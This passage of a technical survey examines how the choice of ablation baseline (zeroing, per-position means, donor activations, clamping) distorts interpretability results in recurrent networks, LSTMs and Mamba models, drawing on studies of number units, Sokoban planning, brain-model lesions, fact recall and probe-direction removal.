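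For a vector state, the product of the transitions replaces the power of $a$, and the change becomes $A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\,d$. In a nonlinear network, a similar product describes small edits, but each $A_t$ is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. Ablations are often large edits, though. If a $\tanh$ unit receives a total input of 3, its output is 0.995. The Jacobian describes the effect of lowering the input by 0.1, which changes the output by only about 0.001, but not the effect of lowering it by 6, which flips the output to $-0.995$.

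Now let $a = 0.99$, let the inputs average 1, and zero the state once at step 400. By step 500 it has received 100 new inputs, so its expected value is

$$\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} = 63.4$$

compared with 99.3 in the intact run. If the experimenter clamps the state at zero instead, it is still zero at step 500 and never recovers while the clamp lasts.

A bad baseline still inflates the error 100 steps after the ablation. Zeroing the state at step 400 causes an average squared error of 9,694 at that step and 1,299 at step 500. Replacing the state with its per-position mean causes errors of 50 and 6.7. Both errors fall by the same factor, so the error from zeroing is still 193 times as large at step 500.

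Zeroing can be fully realistic if it covers all of the model's memory. Some purely recurrent models start with all their memory at zero. If the experimenter zeros all of such a model's memory after token $s$, in every layer and including the few tokens that any short convolution keeps, the model processes the remaining tokens exactly as if the text began at token $s+1$. Copying all the memory from a donor run after token $s$ gives exactly the run on the donor's first $s$ tokens followed by the rest of the original text. Neither equivalence holds when the experimenter replaces only some entries, because the others still carry the original history.

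### Input, state and output

The same state shows how the site changes the result. Each intervention in this table uses zero as the baseline.

| Intervention | Expected state at step 500 | Expected state at step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Output zeroed, steps 401–500 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Input zeroed, steps 401–500 | 35.9 | 76.6 |
| State zeroed once, at step 400 | 63.4 | 86.6 |
| State clamped at zero, steps 400–500 | 0 | 63.4 |

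Replacing the output hides the state from later layers but doesn't change it, so the layer's output is normal again at step 501. Replacing the input stops new writing while the old content decays. Zeroing the state once erases the old content but allows new writing. At step 500, these last two interventions give values of 35.9 and 63.4, which add up to the intact value of 99.3 because the first keeps only what the layer wrote by step 400 and the second keeps only what it wrote afterwards.

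Real layers complicate this. Later layers have their own states, which store the effects of a replaced output long after the ablation ends. If the model is generating text, the replacement may also change which tokens it produces, and those tokens affect the ablated layer's later inputs. In Mamba, the input also sets the decay rate, so changing the input can make old content fade faster or slower.

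In a standard LSTM, the output $h_t$ is also part of the memory, since the gates at the next step depend on it. The cell $c_t$ affects the rest of the network only through $h_t$. Clamping one unit's $h_t$ at zero therefore has the same effect on every other unit as clamping its $c_t$ at zero, for as long as the clamp lasts. When the clamp ends, a unit whose $h_t$ was clamped still has its cell contents, while a unit whose $c_t$ was clamped restarts from a cell value of zero.

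### What a clamp adds

A clamped state loses its memory of earlier inputs and its response to the current one. With $a = 0.99$ and the per-position mean as the baseline, the squared error at step 500 is 50, of which the newest input accounts for only 1. With $a = 0.5$ the error is 1.33, and the newest input still accounts for 1. Clamping the slow state is thus almost purely a memory ablation, whereas clamping the fast one mostly removes current computation. To remove only the memory, one can replace the previous state with a baseline $b_{t-1}$ and let the layer compute the new state as usual:

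$$h_t \leftarrow a\,b_{t-1} + x_t$$

Each step of a clamp overwrites the state from the step before, so only the last step directly affects the state's later values. Clamping a state at zero from step 301 to step 400 leaves it the same at step 500 as zeroing it once at step 400, apart from any effect through other units. The extra 99 steps matter because other units receive the zeroed state during that time.

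Suppose a second unit accumulates the first one's value, $v_t = a v_{t-1} + u_t$, with $a = 0.99$. If the baseline for $u$ is too high by 1 at every step, $v$ is too high by 1 after one step and by 63 after 100. If the errors are random and independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the error in $v$ has a standard deviation of only 6.6 after 100 steps. A small systematic error in the baseline might not matter in a one-step ablation, but under a long clamp it can push the rest of the network far from its usual activity. A pooled mean has this kind of error whenever the expected activation drifts.

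### When later steps restore what was removed

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of recovery. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so each loop plays the role of a time step. In two such models, Ouro and Huginn, the experiment removed the direction in the activations that represents a concept from the prompt. Afterwards, 71% of previously correct answers stayed correct in Ouro and 61% in Huginn. Removing the direction of an unrelated word changed no answers.

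Removing the concept only in Ouro's second loop left all the answers correct. According to the paper, this is because later loops derive the missing content again. Anyone who had tested only that loop would have concluded that Ouro doesn't use the concept. Huginn kept 17 of 28 answers whether the concept was removed only in the last window of loops or in every window. This matches the calculation for a clamped state, where only the last replacement counts, although 28 prompts is a small sample.

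A recurrent layer can recover ablated information only from elsewhere, such as a later token that repeats it or another component that holds a copy. A later write may also make the lost information irrelevant. In the delta rule used by Kimi Delta Attention, a full-strength write ($\beta_t = 1$, with a key of length 1) replaces the value the matrix held under that key. Ablating the old value before that write has no effect on what later tokens read under the key, even if the model relied on the old value until then.

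### Single units in LSTM language models

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how a network stores whether a subject is singular or plural. Their model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text. They fixed the activation of one unit at a time at zero and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy".

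Only two of the 1,300 units had an exceptional effect. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which the model preferred the right form.

| Sentence | Intact | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | drop below 10% |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | drop below 10% | 54.2 |
| The boy greets | 100 | drop below 10% | drop below 10% |

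Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones, but this asymmetry probably depends on the baseline. The input gate of unit 988 opens for singular subjects, and the unit then holds a strongly negative value until the verb. With a plural subject the gate stays mostly closed, so the unit's value is presumably much closer to zero. Zeroing the unit would then change little in plural sentences, but in singular ones it would be similar to substituting the value from a plural sentence. Replacing the value with a mean over both kinds of sentence would put it between the two and might do some damage in each.

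Ablation can miss a unit's role when other units can do the same job, as in the short sentences. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that hold the number of the most recent noun. In "the boy greets", that noun is the subject, so these units give the right answer without unit 988. In "the boy near the cars greets", they hold the number of "cars", which is wrong. Ablating the ten units together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size.

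Clamping a unit over the whole sentence can't show when the unit matters, but its gate values offer some evidence. At a singular subject, unit 988 clears its old content and stores the new number. Its forget gate then stays near 1 and its input gate near 0, apart from a short delay in closing, until the model has to predict the verb. If so, zeroing the cell once before the subject should have no effect, because the unit clears its content at the subject anyway. Zeroing it once during "near the cars" should be almost as harmful as a clamp, because little can restore the number while the input gate is closed. The experiments did not include these one-step ablations.

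Lakretz and colleagues also traced control of those gates to unit 1150, whose activity rises between subject and verb and drops right afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. Ablating unit 1150 could therefore make the model lose the subject's number even though the unit doesn't store it.

The follow-up *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) repeated the experiment on 20 Italian models with a gender-agreement task. When the subject and the intervening noun had different genders, removing one unit sharply reduced average accuracy. Removing the three most important of the 1,300 units lowered it to near chance, at 56% in one condition and 52% in the other. The concentration of memory in a few units therefore extends beyond the original English model.

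### Removing a plan but keeping the present

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network has three LSTM layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board.

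They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. High activity in one of these at a given square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in a particular direction. The other 37 hold the next action, the locations of objects, or content that the researchers could not interpret. To test which channels carry memory from earlier moves, the researchers used a form of recomputation:

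1. Run the network on the previous picture of the board, starting from a zero state.
2. Copy the resulting values of the chosen channels into the actual run, leaving the other channels alone.
3. Let the network process the current picture as usual.

The chosen channels therefore keep what the network can compute from one recent image but lose anything it built up over earlier moves. The table shows results on medium-difficulty levels.

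| Channels replaced | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels. Ablating the path channels did about four times as much damage as ablating the same number of other channels. This is good evidence that long-term planning relies mostly on the path channels, though the others still matter somewhat.

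This replacement stays closer to the network's normal activity than clamping to zero or a constant mean. Each replaced channel receives a value the network computes for a real board, and that value changes as boxes move. A constant would remove the channel's response to the board and could hold the channel at a value that fits no position.

Even so, the replacement isn't entirely natural, because it comes from the first step of a run, when the network has barely begun to plan, and the experiment inserts it beside channels with a longer history. In the linear example, the analogous replacement for the state at step 500 would have an expected value of 1, which is normal at step 1 but nearly 100 too low by then. Using the per-position mean as $b_{t-1}$ in the earlier formula would correct the average and still remove the memory, but when plans are spread over a board, their average may not be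 a sensible plan.

The input shows the whole board at every step, so ablating the state probably removes mainly earlier computation. Results from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, fit this interpretation. The network's plan gets longer and more accurate over the first few steps, and six extra steps of thinking before the first move raise the share of levels solved by 4.7%. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. They also suspected that some interventions made the network malfunction because changing only one square left contradictory information about the others.

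Some bad pushes in this game can't be undone. If an ablation causes one, the level is lost even if the network's plan recovers on the next move, so the solve rate reflects damage to both the plan and the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced whole components with their means, at the first of the three updates before every move:

| Component replaced in all layers | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
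| Forget gate | 2.66% |
| Cell state | 21.28% |
| Hidden state, output gate, or either part of the new write | 100% |

This network still solved most levels with the cell replaced, although the cell is usually described as an LSTM's long-term memory. Most information from earlier steps passes through the hidden state, which feeds into the gates and new writes at the next update. The 100% drops are harder to interpret because replacing the output gate or the new write with its mean disrupts the processing of the current board, and the network would fail without that processing even if its memory were intact. The recomputation experiment is more informative about memory because it spares much of this processing.

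### Lesions in models of the brain

Neuroscientists who train recurrent networks as models of the brain often use "lesion" to mean a clamp at zero. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, compared two places to apply it. They trained networks with 128 recurrent units either to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer or to remember a stimulus during a delay. The activity of some units, called time cells and ramping cells, tracked elapsed time.

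The lesion experiment set chosen units to zero at every step inside the recurrence, so the rest of the network ran without them. The silencing experiment first recorded all the activity from an intact run. It then set the same kinds of units to zero in the recording and fed the result to the layers that choose the action, so the other recurrent units kept their normal activity.

Performance fell in both experiments, but in the silencing experiment it fell only after many more units were removed. In both, time cells and ramping cells were no more important than random units. Lin and colleagues conclude that these cells contribute mainly by sustaining the network's dynamics, and less by giving the output layers information about time. Lesions did little harm in a version of the memory task where the same answer was always right, so they don't disable every computation the network can perform.

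However, the comparison doesn't separate deletion from spoofing. A lesioned unit stops sending useful information to the other units and also sends them zeros, which may be unusual inputs. The resulting errors can accumulate in the recurrent state, whereas in the silencing experiment they affect only the current output. Some of the difference could therefore come from using zero as the replacement value.

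Insanally, Albanna and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity*, tried to limit this problem. Their network of 1,000 spiking units had to respond to one tone and ignore six others. When they disabled a unit's recurrent connections, they replaced its spikes with random ones at the same average rate to keep the total current in the network about the same. They simply silenced the unit's connections to the output.

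The experiment compared units whose firing rate changed strongly during the task with units whose rate hardly changed. The scores are changes in $d'$, which measures how well the network distinguishes the target tone from the others. Before the ablation, $d'$ was about 4.5.

| Site disabled in 60 units | Units with steady rates | Units with changing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Output connections | −1.24 | −0.57 |
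| Recurrent connections | −0.74 | −0.43 |
| Both | −1.58 | −0.92 |

When Insanally and colleagues ablated 60 units, those with steady rates mattered more than those with changing rates at both the output and recurrent sites. When they disabled the output connections of more than a fifth of the 600 output units, the units with changing rates mattered more, but the steady units still mattered more at the recurrent site. A ranking of units by importance therefore depends on where the experimenter intervenes and how many units they ablate together.

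Rate-matched noise avoids the most damaging systematic error in a long clamp, but it works better for steady units than for units that fire mainly during the tone. A steady unit keeps roughly its normal rate throughout, so the noise mainly destroys the timing of its spikes. A unit that normally fires during the tone and rests afterwards receives its average rate at both times, which is too low during the tone and too high afterwards, as with a pooled mean.

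In the same field, *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) removed another confound, the effect of an ablation on the network's later inputs. The network controls where it stops along a track, so an ablation that changes its speed would also change those inputs. The experiment therefore used precomputed inputs and set one neuron's recurrent output to zero while leaving its connection to the output layer intact. Any shift in the preferred stopping point then came from the network's internal dynamics.

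Researchers who model neural activity also treat such interventions as out-of-distribution. *BrainDyn* (2026), for example, uses simulated recordings of perturbed neurons to test models trained only on normal activity.

Animal experiments show what can happen when the rest of the system has time to adapt. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird whose behaviour deteriorated when researchers temporarily inactivated one forebrain region, because this disturbed activity in a second region downstream. The behaviour recovered once the second region had adjusted. Input from the first region had kept the second working normally but wasn't essential to the behaviour, so the harm resembled spoofing. A trained network with fixed weights can't adjust in the same way, so even clamping a state over a whole text is more like a temporary inactivation than a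 permanent lesion.

Brain areas can also back each other up. According to *Methods matter*, permanently removing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements, causes only a temporary deficit, but removing both causes a lasting one. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* adds that impairments are often worst soon after an inactivation, so an area's measured importance depends on the timing of the test.

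### Moving a window through time

A windowed ablation replaces a component for a limited period and lets the model run normally before and after. Experimenters repeat this at different times to find out when the component matters. For instance, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* silenced groups of units separately during the stimuli and the delays of a memory task. It also cut the connections from one group to another at particular times, which tests those connections without completely silencing either group.

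Ablating units for even a short window near the end of a task can disrupt both the computation and the delivery of its answer if some of those units connect directly to the output. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* inactivated units only during the final 650 milliseconds, when the network had to compare two stimuli. It then repeated the experiment, inactivating only units without direct output connections, to separate the comparison from the delivery of the answer.

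*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, extends this approach to whole circuits. It uses windowed interventions to identify the neurons a task needs at each stage. It also calculates Jacobians along the network's normal trajectory to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others at each step. These influences change with the network's activity even though the weights are fixed, as in the $\tanh$ example.

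The method recovered the right neurons in a network built to store a position as a bump of activity on a ring, whether the bump stayed still, travelled or jumped. In a second test, a network had to infer a hidden state from noisy signals, and the circuits the method found matched the full network's performance. In the third, a network had to store a value, switch it when instructed, and follow different rules in different contexts. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reorganised. An ablation over the whole sequence would have shown that both circuits were necessary, but not this difference in timing.

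A later version, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at ICML 2026, applies the method to networks modelled on the brain's visual system. It found that VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neurons, help process unexpected stimuli and have causal effects only at certain times. On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the method identified the circuits precisely and was more robust than selecting neurons by correlation.

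The windowed interventions and the Jacobians can give different results without either being wrong. The Jacobians describe small changes around normal activity, while an intervention may change a neuron's activity by a large amount. Later inputs can also offset an intervention's effect, so the measured effect depends on how long the experimenter waits before scoring the output.

The baseline can distort a map of a state's importance over time, even when the window length and the delay before scoring stay fixed. For the drifting state, a map made with zeros would greatly exaggerate how much its importance grows over the text.

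## Ablation in state-space models: the evidence from Mamba

The simple recurrence in the last two sections kept the same fraction of its state at every step. A Mamba layer instead uses the current token to compute that fraction, what it writes to the state, and how it reads from the state. All three depend on one vector, the input to the recurrence, so replacing this vector changes how the layer forgets, writes and reads at the same time.

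### Three baselines at the input of the recurrence

A miniature Mamba layer shows what this does to each baseline. Let the input $x_t$ and the state $h_t$ be single numbers, let the write and read terms $B_t$ and $C_t$ both equal $x_t$, and let the step size be

$$\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{x_t-2})$$

Mamba uses the same function, called softplus, and the $-2$ stands for its learned bias. The layer multiplies the old state by $e^{-\Delta_t}$, adds $\Delta_t x_t^2$, and outputs $x_t h_t$. Suppose half the tokens have an input of 3 and the other half have $-1$, so the mean is 1. The table shows what happens if the old state is 10 and the experimenter replaces an input of 3.

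| Input | Old state kept | Amount written | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (3) | 27% | 11.8 | 14.5 | 43.5 |
| Zero (0) | 88% | 0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Mean (1) | 73% | 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Donor (−1) | 95% | 0.05 | 9.6 | −9.6 |

With a zero input, the layer writes nothing to the state and reads nothing from it, and the state decays at a rate that depends only on the bias. The same holds in a full-size Mamba layer, where $B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear in the input with no constant term. The mean input produces a write of only 0.3, although the average write over real tokens is 5.9, because the write grows faster than the input. It also gives a step size of 0.31, while real tokens have step sizes of either 1.31 or 0.05. The donor input's write, read and decay terms are consistent with each other because they come from one real token, but its read term is applied to a state built up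 from the original text.

Besides removing the token's own content, each of these replacements preserves more of the old state. The original token would have erased 73% of that state, while the replacements erase between 5% and 27%. Ablating a token that normally clears the memory therefore leaves older content in place, and any effect of that content counts towards the token's measured importance.

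The baselines differ more if the experimenter uses them at every position. Zeros keep the state empty, which has the same effect as zeroing the layer's output. If the mean replaces every input, the state in the example settles at 1.2, whereas the average state in intact runs is 15.2 if the tokens are independent. "Mean ablation" can therefore refer to very different interventions in the same layer, depending on whether the experimenter averages the input or the state. If a donor's inputs replace every input, the recurrence reproduces the donor's run exactly, so the state keeps its usual size.

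### Two searches for the important layers

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested a 370-million-parameter Mamba model on a version of the indirect object task with three names instead of two. They concentrated on three names because the two-name version was too simple and gave misleading results. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office, and the text ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer here is Lucas, and the model answers such prompts correctly about 96% of the time. Each donor prompt changed the names so that a different answer was right.

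Two experiments tested which layers were important. The first replaced the input to each layer with the donor's, one position at a time, and averaged the effects over 80 prompts. The second zeroed each layer's output, which removes everything the layer adds to the residual stream. Layers 0 and 39 stood out in both.

The two experiments used different ablation values and also intervened at different sites, as one changed what a layer receives and the other changed what it passes on. The donor experiment measured the normalised logit difference, while the zero experiment measured the probability of the right name among four candidates. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that these layers matter, because the result held despite these differences. But it is weak evidence about the baselines themselves, because a disagreement could have come from the value, the site or the score.

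Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also removed layers cumulatively, each time zeroing the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least. They could remove about half of the 48 layers with minimal effect. GPT-2 Small was similarly robust, so this tolerance is not unique to Mamba.

### Cutting the movement between tokens

A layer can matter because it moves information between tokens or because it processes each token in place. In Mamba, information can move between tokens through the short convolution or the recurrence. The convolution feeds the recurrence, so replacing the convolution's input with the donor's at every position cuts off both routes.

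To find which layers the task needs for this movement, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a greedy search:

1. Replace the convolution's input in all layers with the donor's.
2. Restore the layer that improves accuracy the most.
3. Repeat until accuracy reaches about 90%.

They ran the search separately for each combination of sentence template and name change. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every set, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, even though it had stood out in both earlier experiments. They conclude that layer 0 mostly processes tokens in place. Part of its contribution may also pass through the gate that multiplies the recurrence's output. The search left this gate's input unchanged, whereas resampling the whole layer's input changed it.

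The search removed only task-specific movement, because a matched donor preserves any signal common to both prompts, such as "the second sentence has begun". Layers outside the small sets may therefore still move plenty of information needed for both prompts. A layer can also use information from several tokens without moving it, if an earlier unpatched layer has already gathered it at one position.

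### One name at several sites

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared each token's contribution to layer 39's state with the state at other positions, and found that the lasting contributions came one token after each name. Either an earlier layer had already moved the names forward, or layer 39's own convolution did so. This offset matters for anyone choosing where to intervene.

They tested this by resampling the convolution's parts separately. The convolution combines the current position with the three before it, using separate weights for each. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the part for the current position would matter at the token after the name. Instead, the part that looks one token back mattered, so layer 39's convolution does the moving. (The part that looks three tokens back was always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code.)

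Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also put the donor's values into the state, and then into the layer's output, at each position. Together with the other experiments, this gives a different set of important positions for each site:

| Site in layer 39 | Where a replacement changes the answer |
|---|---|
| Input to the convolution | at the changed name |
| Input to the recurrence | one token later |
| State | from one token later until the end |
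| Output of the layer | at the final token |

The state carries the name forward over a long stretch, so replacing it at any single point along the way has much the same effect. Replacing the recurrence's input only at the name would probably have little effect, and a researcher who tried only that could wrongly conclude that layer 39 does not use the name.

One test behind the last row cut all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the final token, and accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that the cut connections may be mostly irrelevant, or a backup may take over when they are cut. An automated circuit search, which also used donors, found the same one-token shift. The circuit it produced was 88% accurate on new prompts.

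### Writing in a different name

Averages can also insert information. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recorded the recurrence's input in layer 39 one token after each name, and averaged 50 to 100 of these vectors for every name in every position. They then tried to make the model answer with a different name in two ways. With $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ as the averages for the two names, these were

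$$x \leftarrow m_{\text{new}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \leftarrow x - m_{\text{old}} + m_{\text{new}}$$

The second method raised the new name's logit above the original's more than 95% of the time. The paper describes plain replacement as working only "adequately".

The second method changes only the part of the vector that differs between the average names, so it keeps the other information about the prompt that plain replacement discards. In Mamba, this probably also keeps the write, read and decay terms closer to the values the original token would have produced. The method's success suggests that the model represents names roughly linearly at this site.

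Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth were much less compatible with the first three. The later positions hold names that the prompt has already mentioned, so the model seems to represent a first and a second mention differently. A single average over all mentions of "John" would mix the two representations. The interchangeability of the first three is harder to interpret, because the model may not record their order or may compensate for a name that carries the wrong position information.

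### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* used donor prompts to find where a larger, 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba recalls facts. For a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan played, the donor prompt named Pelé instead. The experiment restored activations from the original prompt in the donor's run to find which ones brought back "basketball".

Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers (the early site) and at the last token of the prompt in late layers (the late site). Restoring the recurrence's output had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models. Unlike transformers, which have MLP blocks that are important only at the early site, Mamba had no component specific to that site.

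A second experiment restored the residual stream at one position while holding one kind of component there at its donor values. At the subject's last token, holding any of the three kinds of component sharply reduced recovery in about the first 27 layers. Holding whole layer outputs reduced it the most, followed by the gates and then the recurrence. This order is partly a result of the design, because a layer's output includes the contributions of both its gate and its recurrence.

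The study switched to a pooled mean to block information from a token. It averaged the input to the convolution over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and substituted that average at the chosen token, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the words that state the relation, such as "professionally played", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in early-middle layers. Blocking the subject lowered it in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. The late drop fits the donor experiments, which found that the recurrence's output had strong effects in the same layers.

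When a pooled mean replaces one token's vector, the convolution spreads it over the recurrence's inputs at four positions, mixing it with the real vectors of neighbouring tokens at each. Each mixture then sets the write, read and decay terms at its position, so the intervention also disturbs how the layer processes the next three tokens. Those tokens and all later ones also lose access to the blocked token, so the experiment can't isolate the information that reaches the final token directly from the blocked one.

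### Blocking one token from another

In a transformer, a researcher can stop one token from attending to another and leave the other connections in place. Mamba has no attention weights, but its unrolled recurrence adds up a separate weighted term for each earlier token. Subtracting the term for token $k$ from the output at token $q$ removes $k$'s direct contribution. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* tried this and found that information from the blocked token could often still reach $q$. Mamba's convolution had copied some of that token's content into the next three inputs, which reach $q$ through their own terms. A nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much to subtract from those terms.

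Endy, Grosbard and colleagues argue in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) that simply setting the weights between chosen tokens to zero works well enough. They did this in nine consecutive layers and tested 672 facts for which all their models gave the right answer. Blocking the final token's access to the subject in late-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Blocking the first token had a much larger effect in GPT-2 than in the Mamba models.

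Zero is a natural baseline for a term in a sum, because removing the term leaves the other terms unchanged. But zeroing the term doesn't remove all of token $k$'s influence. Some still leaks through the convolution, and token $k$ also sets the decay $A_k$, which scales the contributions of all earlier tokens. The leak could be substantial, given that the names in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's model entered the state one token late. A large drop is therefore decent evidence that the final token uses the connection, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the final token doesn't depend on token $k$.

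In one very strange result, Endy and colleagues blocked the final token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba, and the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They leave the explanation to future work. The connection may normally suppress the right answer, or the zeros may create an unusual combination of activations that happens to favour it. Repeating the experiment with a donor's contribution in place of the zeros might help distinguish these explanations.

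Endy and colleagues also compared channels with different decay rates. Blocking information flow from the subject to the final token in only the slowest-decaying third of channels had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all of them, while blocking it in the fastest-decaying third did almost nothing. Blocking the fast channels had so little effect partly because their contribution has mostly decayed by the time it reaches the final token. The experiment confirms that slow channels carry the fact over a distance, but it doesn't test what fast channels do for nearby tokens.

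The width of the window matters too. Blocking nine layers did much more damage in the smallest Mamba, where they make up 37.5% of the 24 layers, than in larger models. With narrower windows, the smallest model's results were closer to those of the others.

### The induction circuit

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced induction, the prediction of "B" after "A B … A", in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They used path patching, which inserts an activation from a donor input but lets its effects spread only along chosen routes, keeping activations on the other routes at their original values. Their donor input had a different token in place of the first B.

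They first patched the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 had the largest effect on the score of B, and layer 20 had a weaker one. They then patched the inputs that had built up the state in layer 17. Only the input one token after B had much effect. Finally, they patched what the convolution had combined to form that input, and found that the input drew on both A and B.

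The information enters the state one token late, as in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's model. Wang and colleagues also saw this delay in an early look at the indirect object task, though they don't know why Mamba learns it. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found a variant of it in small Mamba models trained to look up the value paired with a key. In the models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution usually moved the key and its value to the next key.

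Two studies measured the convolution's importance by training models with and without it. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), adding the convolution while keeping the recurrence fixed raised recall by about 0.45. A better rule for updating the state raised recall by about 0.3 without the convolution, but only 0.03 with it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that leaving out the convolution lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on a task where the order of operations matters and by 6.8 points on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), but made no significant difference to counting nested brackets. Unlike ablation, training without the convolution lets the rest of the model adapt to its absence, so these results are not directly comparable with ablation gaps.

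### Zeroing subspaces

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used zero ablation to rank parts of the 130-million-parameter Mamba. They identified layer 20 as a bottleneck and selected 668 of its 768 "activation subspaces" by how much their activity varied. They then zeroed these one at a time and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy fell by at least 2% when they zeroed any one of 435 subspaces, and changed little for another 155.

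These effects can't be separate shares of the model's accuracy, because 435 losses of at least 2% add up to at least 870%. Many of the subspaces may be needed for the same computation, so that removing any one disrupts it. Some of the damage may also come from setting values to zero, especially where a subspace has a large average value. Replacing each subspace with its mean instead would test this.

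Ablation in layer 20 produced a KL divergence from the intact model of 813, compared with 1.0 in the layers on either side. If this is the ordinary divergence per token, most of it must come from spoofing, because a model that had lost all information and guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

Mohan and colleagues attribute much of the bottleneck to the step-size bias. Zeroing the recurrence's input would leave this part of the mechanism active, because the bias alone sets the decay rate when the input is zero.

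They also ablated subspaces while the model completed factual statements. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by between 46% and 475% for all nine kinds of fact in Mamba. In a transformer of similar size, perplexity fell for seven of the nine. They infer that Mamba stores facts in fewer, overlapping subspaces. This seems plausible, but the subspaces in the two models are not equivalent, and an ablation that usually improves the transformer's predictions is unlikely to have removed the facts needed to complete the statements.

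The ranking was useful for steering. Multiplying the more important subspaces by 5 and the neutral ones by 2 improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. This supports the choice of subspaces but doesn't show how much of each measured drop came from lost information.

### Removing a probe's direction

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. If it succeeds, researchers often remove the direction it uses by setting the activation's component along that direction to zero. Many take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needs the quantity, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

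Jiang shows that both inferences can fail. Suppose a model stores the same number $y$ in two places, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it also uses the first copy, and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model could do the task without $y$, because $y$ is still there. New probes also recovered the removed quantity in trained models. For parity in a four-layer Mamba, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 afterwards.

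Results from a larger, pretrained Mamba show how misleading it can be to ablate a single direction. Jiang fine-tuned the 130-million-parameter model on parity and on nested brackets. Copying the residual stream after layer 22 from the original run into a donor's run, at the position where the model gives its answer, recovered 97.5% of the difference in logits on parity and 98.4% on brackets. Only one layer was left to run, and it still had the donor's history at every other position. The activation at the answer position was therefore almost sufficient to determine the answer. Yet removing the probe's direction for parity in the final layers lowered accuracy by only about 0.02%. That direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it hardly changed the activation.

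A better test removes directions repeatedly, training a new probe after each removal, until no probe succeeds or the test reaches a limit. Removing up to 256 of the 768 dimensions this way eliminated 89% of the model's above-chance accuracy on parity, while removing equally many random dimensions eliminated 1.3%. On brackets, the figures were 71% and 10%. Even this removal was usually incomplete, since the probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models. The results also varied a lot between training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

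The choice of baseline remains an issue here, since zeroing a component also removes its mean. Jiang compared single probe directions with random directions of similar variance, but these controls do not account for differences in the mean. Replacing each component with its mean would account for them.

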